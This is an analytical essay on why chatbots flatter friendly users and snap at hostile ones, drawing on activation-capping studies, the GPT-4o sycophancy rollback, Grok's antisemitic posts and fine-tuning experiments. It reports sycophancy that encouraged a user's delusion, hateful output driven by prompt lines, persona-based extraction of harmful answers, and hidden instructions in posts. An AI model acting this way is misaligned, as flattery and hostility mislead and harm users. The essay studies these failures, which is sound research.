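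Some of the drifting models became extremely sycophantic. A simulated user who believed he was awakening an AI mentioned that his family was worried, and Qwen told him, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." Lu and colleagues replayed such conversations while limiting how far the model could move from the assistant, a method they call activation capping. If *p* is the model's current position on the axis, τ is the lowest position allowed and v is the axis itself (scaled to length 1), then

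new activations = old activations + max(τ − p, 0) × v

If τ = 5, capping raises a value of 3 by 2 and leaves a value of 7 unchanged. With capping, Qwen hedged about AI consciousness and stopped encouraging the delusion. On separate prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

So a model that loses the assistant character could plausibly flatter users more. The study didn't measure hostility toward users, so we don't know whether that would increase too. One reason to expect it is that "bitter" lies at the end of the trait axis farthest from the assistant. But distance from the assistant doesn't determine how the model behaves. An angel and a demon were about equally far from it, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

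A supporter of the matching explanation could reply that the user's tone determines which character replaces the assistant, so a hostile user gets the demon. The two explanations make different predictions when something other than the user's tone or opinions causes the drift, such as a long, civil discussion of machine consciousness. If the model has lost its usual character, it should be more likely than before to flatter one new user and snap at another. If it is only matching, it should react to an insult just as it would have at the start, because the discussion contained no hostility to match.

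Long coding sessions might provide such a test. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models from ten organisations in sessions that could run to thousands of steps, and found that some drifted substantially from the assistant character. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. This drift seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character, but their conversations were far shorter. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner. Programming gives a model little emotion or opinion to match, so the drift suggests that a model can lose its character without taking on the user's.

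### Agents that take the other side's role

The most literal cases of a model becoming like the other speaker occur when two models talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one model act as a customer and another as a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller, for instance by proposing a package that the hotel then accepted. This happened in 5–70% of conversations, depending on the model and the product, and began at turn 7.6 on average. Telling the customer that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue reduced this only modestly. Making GPT and Claude models state their role in every message cut the rate to about 9%.

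This apparently strong convergence ran mostly in one direction, with customers taking on the seller's role much more often than sellers took on the customer's. A general tendency to match the other speaker should affect both sides. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise the business side of such exchanges. A chatbot's usual job is to serve people, so a customer that starts offering packages may be returning to that default rather than matching the seller.

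The return to a default doesn't explain everything either. If it did, a model playing a patient would slip just as easily into the doctor's role, but role-taking was much rarer in medical consultations, and most of the models never did it. Role-taking also seems to depend on how researchers present the conversation. *SPASM* (2026) found it was frequent when the conversation history was simply joined together, which suggests that models sometimes fail to distinguish their own lines from the other speaker's.

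Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, separated the partner's influence from the model's own tendencies. When each model debated a copy of itself for 20 turns, it ended up with its own characteristic way of talking, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they changed each other's way of talking, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Models therefore did match their partners in these debates, but how much they did so depended on the partner as well as the model.

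Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy matched the other's positive tendencies and slightly amplified them.

Ordinary matching can't make warmth grow when two copies of a model talk to each other. If both have the same default warmth, each reply's distance from that default is *a* times that of the previous message. With *a* = 0.5, a message that is 0.2 warmer than the default gets a reply that is 0.1 warmer, the next is 0.05 warmer, and the pair soon return to the default. Warmth grows only if *a* is above 1. With *a* = 1.2, the 0.2 becomes 0.24, then 0.29, and so on.

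But the same overshooting should also turn slight irritation into a furious quarrel. Habib and colleagues had models debate Bangla insults, and even on that subject the models nearly always made peace. Those were different models with different instructions, so the comparison is rough. Still, if warmth grows between chatbots and hostility fades, the models are tending toward warmth in particular rather than matching the other speaker.

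## What happened when chatbots were told to match the user's tone?

In 2025, two chatbots that had been instructed to match the user's tone misbehaved so badly that their developers stepped in within days. In April, OpenAI's GPT-4o began praising almost anything its users said. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic abuse. Both companies had changed other things as well, which makes it harder to attribute the behavior to the instruction. A supporter of the matching hypothesis could still see the two cases as a rough experiment in which one kind of instruction produced sycophancy in one model and hostility in another.

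### GPT-4o and the user's "vibe"

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies of the prompts that someone else extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included instructions to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

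OpenAI later confirmed that the old line didn't cause the flattery, according to an update to Willison's post. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had encouraged the opposite reading at the time by writing that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. If they are right, GPT-4o had the same instruction before the update, when it flattered people less. Sunday's change doesn't isolate the line's effect either, because OpenAI removed the line and added a warning against flattery at the same time.

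OpenAI blamed the model's training instead. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

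This explanation fits the approval hypothesis well. The new ratings came from the people the model was talking to, who have more reason than hired raters to enjoy it when the model agrees with them. Users who tried the update before its release also seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". But OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no tests that separated the effects of the changes.

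The instruction to match the user could still have contributed. A model might at first interpret "match the user's vibe" as advice about formality, then interpret it as permission to agree once training has rewarded agreement. Running the updated model with and without the instruction would test this, but OpenAI reports no such comparison in either of its accounts.

OpenAI also listed "fueling anger" and "reinforcing negative emotions" among the update's faults, so the model did more than become nicer. If a user is furious with her sister and the chatbot angrily tells her she is right, it has matched both her tone and her stance. A model trained on her ratings might respond the same way, because people often like an ally in a quarrel. OpenAI's accounts don't mention the model insulting the users themselves.

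### Grok and the tone of the thread

X users can summon Grok by tagging it in a public post, so its replies can depend on what several people have written. Late on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around the model added old instructions to its prompt. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler before xAI disabled it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

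xAI said it had run "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and it blamed three lines. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". Another told it that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

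Few developers have blamed a model's hateful output on an instruction to match tone as directly as xAI did. But xAI gave no results for individual instructions, and it deleted all the old ones at once. It also had an interest in blaming leftover code rather than its model or its deliberate choices. xAI called the code "deprecated", which suggests that Grok had run with those instructions before. It didn't say whether they had caused the same trouble then.

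Grok had other encouragement to provoke people. Around the weekend of 4 July, xAI had changed Grok's published system prompt. The new version included instructions not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*) and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased (Fortune, 2025).

Instructions like these can change a model's default opinions without changing how strongly it matches the user. The *New York Times* tested Grok's answers to political questions as xAI changed its prompts. The Decoder reported that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, although they still leaned left on topics such as abortion.

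Observers disagreed about whether the new prompt could explain Grok's outburst. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi didn't believe that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused it, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model, but he wrote this before xAI disclosed the old instructions. He also noted that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally. If both versions used the same model, this counts against retraining and supports xAI's claim that the fault lay in the public bot's instructions. xAI seems not to have considered permission to be "politically incorrect" dangerous on its own. The company removed it from Grok 3 after the incident, but the prompt for the newer Grok 4 still allowed such statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder reported.

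The formula shows why it is hard to tell which instruction caused the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Grok has a default tone of 0.6 and a matching strength of *a* = 0.2. The instruction about causing offence lowers the default to −0.2, and the instruction about tone raises *a* to 0.7. A hateful post has a tone of −0.8.

| Instructions | Reply to a neutral post | Reply to a hateful post |
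|---|---|---|
| Neither line | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Tone line only | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| Offence line only | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Both lines | −0.20 | −0.62 |

In a hateful thread, either line alone makes Grok about equally hostile, so only its replies to neutral posts can show whether its default has changed. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without being prompted, which suggests that its default had changed. But thezvi points out that posts to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of an innocent question may not show everything Grok read.

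### Were the two failures really opposites?

According to xAI's explanation, Grok adopted both the tone and the opinions of users who were hateful about other people. The explanation does not concern users who insulted Grok, so the failure was not mainly a case of returned hostility. Of the four hypotheses, only matching specifically predicts that a model would adopt both tone and opinions.

GPT-4o's tendency to fuel anger looks like a milder version of the same failure. Both models went along with their users, and the results differed partly because the models had different users.

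This supports the matching hypothesis more than a simple contrast between a flatterer and a bully would, but only weakly. xAI had told Grok to reflect the tone of posts, so Grok's hostility shows only that it could follow the instruction, not that it tends to match hostility without one. Blevins and colleagues found that models match style without being told to, but they didn't test hostility. The separate-causes hypothesis can also explain Grok's behavior, since one instruction encouraged it to offend people and another encouraged it to follow the thread.

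### Experiments with instructions to match

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can vary one instruction and keep the model the same. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports the most relevant one, in which 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. For some participants, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, before each reply, a program analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into a new instruction, such as to adopt a casual and social tone.

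The adaptive instructions didn't significantly increase average matching of function words, but they kept it steadier over the conversation, whereas it declined with the fixed instruction. The effect may have been weak because an instruction to sound casual gives little guidance on how many articles or prepositions to use. The model may also have been matching its users already, which would leave less room for the instruction to increase matching.

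Users either didn't notice the extra steadiness or didn't like it. They rated the chatbot with the fixed style as more adaptive (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74) and were more satisfied with it. Brandt and Wang suggest that frequent changes of style made the other chatbot seem incoherent. These users preferred the chatbot that wasn't told to match their style, which complicates the idea that people's approval teaches models to match style. But they may have disliked the abrupt changes rather than the matching.

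More specific instructions seem to work better. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij et al., 2025) describes a study by Srivastava and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo helped people plan trips. The researchers told the model either to use words and idioms similar to the user's or to avoid them, and the replies differed significantly in how closely they matched the user. The comparison shows that a model can adjust its matching on request, but it doesn't show how closely a model matches users without such instructions. The model could have produced the whole difference by avoiding the user's words when told to.

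None of these experiments measured whether an instruction about tone also changes agreement or hostility. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used the reverse design, varying only the chatbots' stance. The replies and participants' impressions confirmed that the chatbots behaved as intended, so stance instructions can work while tone instructions stay fixed.

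A test of the matching hypothesis would keep the stance instructions fixed and add a line such as "match the user's tone". Like the test proposed for a matching steering vector, it would check whether a change that made the model ruder to hostile users also made it agree more with friendly users who are wrong. The wording matters because GPT-4o's old prompt mentioned the user's "preference" as well as tone, and a model could easily take that as a request to agree.

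This experiment would be easy to run, since it needs no access to the model's internals. But a positive result might instead occur because the model infers from the instruction that its developer wants users to feel pleased, and so agrees with them.

### When ChatGPT began to swear

In August 2026, ChatGPT users began reporting that it was swearing in ordinary conversations. The change coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed a connection, according to the Russian report *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (Hi-News.ru, 2026).

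Graham Barlow describes in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* how ChatGPT swore while he was complaining to it about characters in an animated series. It used the f-word to describe how awful one character's actions were, though he had written nothing stronger than "God damn". He thought it had matched his informal tone. OpenAI's written guidelines allow a user's tone to override the default of not swearing. If ChatGPT was matching him, it overshot, because its language was stronger than his. The swearing supported his opinion and wasn't hostile to him, and it made him enjoy the conversation more.

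Other users disagreed about whether ChatGPT was copying them. According to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, Alexis Boger told *Business Insider* that it had begun "mirroring my profanity-laced style", and it offered her a recipe for "big ass kolaches", a kind of pastry. But Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* quotes a Reddit user who ruled out imitation because they had never sworn at ChatGPT.

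That user's experience is more informative than Boger's. Suppose that before the update, ChatGPT swore in 1% of its replies to messages without swearing and 6% of its replies to messages with swearing, so that *a* = 0.05. If the update raised both rates by three percentage points, *a* would still be 0.05, but people who swear would see more swearing and might well conclude that ChatGPT was imitating them. Only people who don't swear could tell that the default had changed. We can't get these rates from anecdotes by people who were surprised enough to post, but OpenAI could calculate them from its logs.

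Models also swear when there is no swearing user to match. The analysis firm Vals searched transcripts from 102 models for profanity and found none from 88 of them. The other 14 swore almost entirely in their written reasoning, usually when they were stuck, according to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). Attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, suspects that developers are training models on harder problems, and that models that reach dead ends repeat the language of frustrated people in their training data.

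## What would a shared cause change about training?

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot agrees with friendly users' mistakes and snaps at rude users. If the matching hypothesis is right, training the model to keep its own tone and stance whoever is speaking should work for both problems, and training against either one should also reduce the other. In the running example, halving *a* makes the model kinder to the hostile user, as shown earlier, and changes its response to a confident user's false claim from a hedge (0.10) to a correction (−0.35).

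The other hypotheses lead to different advice. If the warmth scale hypothesis is right, training a model to agree less also makes it colder, so the developer has to watch for harshness. If the model does what wins approval, the developer has to change what training rewards. If the causes are separate, each fault needs its own examples and tests, and reducing one is no evidence that the other has improved.

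### Calm replies to blunt users

The experiments in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* come closest to the remedy that would make sense if a tendency to match the user caused both sycophancy and hostility. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Here the examples paired blunt, sceptical users with calm chatbots, to keep warm models from helping with harmful requests. In the first experiment, four small models each trained on 1,431 conversations and then received 300 harmful requests.

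| Harmful requests the model did not refuse | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| After ordinary empathetic conversations | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| After conversations with blunt users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

Llama's large improvement is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had picked blunt users as the best of ten personality settings by testing Llama on the same harmful requests. The two sets of conversations also came from different collections, so they differed in more than the users' manners.

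The second experiment was better controlled. GPT-4o rewrote the same real ChatGPT conversations in three ways: with warmer replies, with blunter users, or with blunter users and warm, de-escalating replies. Training on the last version reduced harmful compliance in all four models on two sets of prompts, but only three of its eight differences from ordinary warmth training were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a third experiment, on mental health conversations, five of eight differences were significant.

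The scoring may also have favoured the de-escalating replies. On the harmful requests, a program counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and a de-escalating reply may well apologise without refusing. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because making the users blunter also helped when the chatbot's replies didn't change.

This training is close to the kind the matching hypothesis supports, because it breaks the usual link between the user's tone and the reply's. But if the examples include only blunt users, a model can fit them and still match the user's tone. Suppose the users are at −0.5 and the replies at 0.6. A model with *a* = 0 and a default of 0.6 fits these examples, but so does a model with *a* = 0.2 and a default of 0.875. The second model would answer the friendly user from the running example at 0.88, which is more effusive than the original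 reply at 0.75. Adding friendly users who receive equally calm replies would rule out the second model.

The experiments measured harmful compliance and warmth, so they don't show whether the models became less sycophantic or less likely to return insults. Complying with a harmful request resembles agreeing with a false claim, but a model could easily do one without the other.

### Does training on tone change stance?

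The Oxford Internet Institute researchers tried to train models on tone alone. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies warmer while keeping their meaning and facts the same, then fine-tuned five models on the results. The models became less accurate and endorsed more of their users' mistakes. If tone and stance had entirely separate causes, this training should have left stance unchanged.

This is the best evidence from training that the two are connected. Part of the connection may come from the training examples, though, because their warmer style included validating language, and validating someone's view is close to agreeing with it. The result also fits the warmth scale better than matching, because matching doesn't predict that a warmer default would make a model adopt more of the user's beliefs.

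To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't causing the errors, the researchers also trained models on a "cold" version of the same replies. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the 2025 version of the study, did this with two models, and the 2026 version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were lower than the warm models' in every condition.

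However, only Llama 70B improved, and only slightly, while the cold versions of Qwen and GPT-4o stayed close to the originals. Adding warmth therefore hurt more than removing it helped, and making an ordinary assistant colder may do little to reduce sycophancy. The experiment also doesn't show whether colder models are harsher with rude users, because "cold" here meant direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

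The two teams got different results on whether warmth training weakens refusals. Oxford's warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but in the experiments with blunt users, ordinary warmth training made two of the four small models comply more often. Those experiments used a learning rate (the size of each training step) twenty times the one Oxford used for its open models. The heavier fine-tuning could have weakened refusals even if warmth played no part.

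Preventive steering might let a developer train on warm examples without some of the side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this method as adding a persona vector to a model during fine-tuning. If the examples would push the model towards sycophancy, a sycophancy vector supplies that push, so the model has less need to learn it. The developer removes the vector after fine-tuning.

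Adding a sycophancy vector during training and removing it afterward works without side effects only if the vector contains nothing but sycophancy. Suppose the training examples have a warmth of 0.6 and the vector adds 0.2. The model learns to supply only the other 0.4, so its warmth drops to 0.4 when the vector is removed. The developer can't avoid this loss if sycophancy is one end of a scale of warmth. But if sycophancy comes from matching the user, a vector made from equal numbers of examples with friendly and hostile users could avoid it.

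Character training is a broader approach, in which developers train a model to have a particular personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three models 11 characters, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. If matching is the problem, a kinder character wouldn't be enough. With a default tone of 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, a caring model's tone would still drop to 0 with a user at −0.8. Its training would have to show the character staying the same with all kinds of users. The caring and malevolent versions could also test the warmth scale, which predicts that the malevolent one would flatter friendly users least.

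### Would a different reward be enough?

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends that developers reward models less for pleasing users when this conflicts with correcting them, and that they reward truthful disagreement. The approval hypothesis implies the same advice, which will help most if models become sycophantic during preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The table shows their results averaged across the three models.

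| Type of sycophancy | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training made little difference. It increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose more in the final stage, from 82% to 94%. Yang and colleagues describe that stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is meant to reward correct answers rather than popular ones.

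Instruction tuning seems to have made models less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to agree with users' opinions and protect their self-image. A single cause would not easily produce these opposite changes, even among kinds of sycophancy. However, the comparison with pretrained models is rough because those models needed a different prompt and often wrote incoherent replies, which the researchers excluded.

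Human preferences could still have contributed earlier. Instruction-tuning datasets often contain answers written by older chatbots that had gone through preference training, so a new model could pick up the raters' preferences by imitating those answers. Preference training can also help fix a fault it didn't cause. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, it reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers.

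Changing the reward had only a small effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with marking schemes. Schemes that favoured the opposites of supportiveness and similar values reduced inappropriate agreement by about one percentage point compared with a neutral scheme. But the three-point gap between these schemes and those that favoured supportiveness and similar values had nearly doubled in the second half of training, so longer training might have a larger effect. GPT-4o's 2025 update suggests that a badly chosen reward can do more damage than it did in this experiment.

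The OLMo 3 results give some support to the idea that sycophancy and hostility have separate causes. Instruction tuning made the model more likely to agree with opinions, and in the steering experiments the same stage strengthened its "sycophantic" vector and weakened its "impolite" one. A developer who saw this would need to test each behaviour after every training stage, because an average score could stay the same while one behaviour increased and the other decreased.

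### When a model stops listening

Training against sycophancy can also make a model reject correct suggestions from users. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. The user then suggested the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted the correct answer only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

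A model need not be contrarian to behave this way. One with *a* = 0 would do even worse, because it would ignore the user and keep all its wrong answers. A truly contrarian model, with *a* below 0, would also abandon correct answers when the user agreed with them. The low acceptance rates could therefore result from training that made the model hold its own stance, which is the remedy the matching hypothesis implies.

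That recommendation needs a qualification, because what a user says is often evidence. Suppose a model assigns an answer a 30% chance of being right before the user suggests it, and users are three times as likely to suggest that answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The suggestion raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.29, which is a probability of 56%, so the model should change its answer. If the model had started at 5%, the same suggestion would raise the probability only to about 14%, and the model should keep its original answer. A good model therefore lets the user affect its stance only as much as the evidence justifies.

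Training a model to make this distinction seems difficult. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for reducing unsupported agreement often also made models less responsive to real evidence, even when training targeted both goals at once. Unsupported agreement and responsiveness to evidence relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, though the amount of overlap varied between models and tasks. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than anyone has found for sycophancy and hostility, and it links sycophancy to a behaviour developers want to keep.

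Instructions can have a milder side effect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that models told not to be sycophantic switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one less often, by up to 6.5 points in several settings. But the instruction sometimes made them uncertain about answers they had previously got right.

A model can reject a correct suggestion politely, so these results don't show that training against sycophancy makes models rude. The main evidence for that risk is still the steering experiment in which Claude became harsher as it became less sycophantic.

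One way to avoid overcorrection is to train on users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For each question, the user offered a wrong answer in one pair and the right answer in another. The better reply corrected the wrong answer and accepted the right one, so a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing.

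### Which kinds of matching should stay?

Removing all matching would make a chatbot much less useful. It should answer in Spanish when asked in Spanish. It should also adjust its wording and level of detail when explaining a drug's side effects to a worried parent or a pharmacist, though the drug's risks are the same for both.

Developers can't always give a model information that could help it tailor its answers to a user without also encouraging it to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models such information in a one-paragraph profile of the user. When the profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference. The researchers suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for correcting the user.

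Adding a user profile raised agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. A model can evidently be given a lot of information about a user without agreeing with them much more often, although some of the Claude models agreed so rarely without a profile that its effect may have been hard to detect.

Changing a model's style wouldn't make its agreement harmless either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment on imagined quarrels that varied whether a chatbot sounded friendly and human-like. In both styles, sycophantic replies affected how right people thought they were and how willing they were to make amends. Removing the gushing but leaving the agreement would therefore probably fix the less important problem.

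### How OpenAI and Anthropic approach tone and judgement

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by how easily other instructions can override them. Guidelines are the weakest kind because context alone can override them. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who implicitly permits swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update separately clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

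OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. That version is built around five values, including honesty and care, and warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that guidelines are still weak defaults. So the model can decide whether to swear based on the user's manner, while honesty is one of the document's core values.

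The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this included kindness and loving humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style. The Oxford experiments give him some support, because training models to be warmer was supposed to affect only style but also affected accuracy. If anything, though, the warmer models made more mistakes, so the experiments don't show that an instruction to be kind improves accuracy.

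On the same day, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The note describes a change in wording and doesn't cover whether the model also agrees less often with users' mistakes.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and thoughtful, and contrasts giving Claude clear rules with cultivating good judgement. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, and the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. Anthropic's approach therefore relies more on Claude noticing for itself when a friendlier manner has begun to change what it tells the user.

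Both approaches require a model to adapt its tone more freely than its judgement. If changes in tone and judgement turn out to share a cause, describing the difference in a document won't be enough, and the training examples will have to separate them. The examples would need to include friendly replies that disagree with the user, which the Oxford researchers suggest taking from people such as skilled therapists, and calm replies that agree with a rude user who is right.

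### An experiment that could decide

The best way to tell the hypotheses apart is to train a model against one fault and measure the other. The model must have both faults to begin with. Many current assistants rarely return insults, so researchers might need an early version of an open model, or one they had deliberately trained to return them.

They would test it on nine kinds of message, in which the user is friendly, neutral or hostile, and makes a correct claim, a false claim or no claim. A hostile user with a correct claim might write, "Any idiot knows Canberra is the capital." Separate judges would score the reply's tone towards the user and its stance on the claim. Rewriting each reply in neutral language before judging its stance would help keep friendliness from counting as agreement. The researchers should also keep replies to a similar length.

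One copy of the model would be trained only to avoid false agreement, using examples with neutral users and neutral replies in which half of the users' claims are correct and half are false. Another copy would be trained only not to return insults, using requests that contain no claims, and would learn to be equally calm with friendly and hostile users. A third would get sham training, as in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, with the same number of updates but no consistent preference to learn, to show whether training by itself changes the results.

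| Hypothesis | Train only against false agreement: what happens to hostile replies? | Train only against returned insults: what happens to agreement with friendly users who are wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | They become less common | It falls |
| Approval | They stay about as common, but needless apologies may fall | It stays about the same, because agreeing still wins approval |
| Warmth scale | They become more common | It rises, because the model has become warmer |
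| Separate causes | They stay about as common | It stays about the same |

The approval and separate-causes hypotheses make similar predictions here, but the model's apologies to hostile users could help distinguish them. Under the approval hypothesis, a model that has learned that pleasing users is no longer rewarded should also stop apologizing excessively to hostile ones. The test should also include users who make correct claims, because if all the users were wrong, a model that disagreed with everyone would not appear sycophantic.

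The experiment would need many replies. Even with 1,000 replies for each kind of message, a rate of around 20% would have to change by about 3.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The marking schemes in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment had a smaller effect than that.

Several studies have used parts of this design. The Oxford researchers tested nine versions of each question, including one from an angry user, with and without a false belief from the user. Anger did not significantly change how much accuracy models lost from warmth training, whereas sadness increased the loss from 7.4 to 11.9 points. But none of the users held a correct belief, and the researchers measured the warmth of replies on a separate set of prompts.

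Some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test messages come from hostile users, but none makes a straightforwardly correct claim. The hostility may also be too faint to test. When two automated judges examined a sample of messages written to use tactics such as hostility or flattery, they agreed that the intended tactic was the main one in only 23.3% of them. *AfriSyCo* (2026) mentions two more designs that researchers could borrow from. SycoBench-600 separately tests whether models resist misleading pressure and whether they accept real corrections, and a medical study by Ping and colleagues tests every combination of several conversation features.

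The quickest way to test this may be to extend the experiments with blunt users, since the code and data are public. Researchers could retrain the models with some friendly users added, then check whether the models agree with fewer false claims and return fewer insults.
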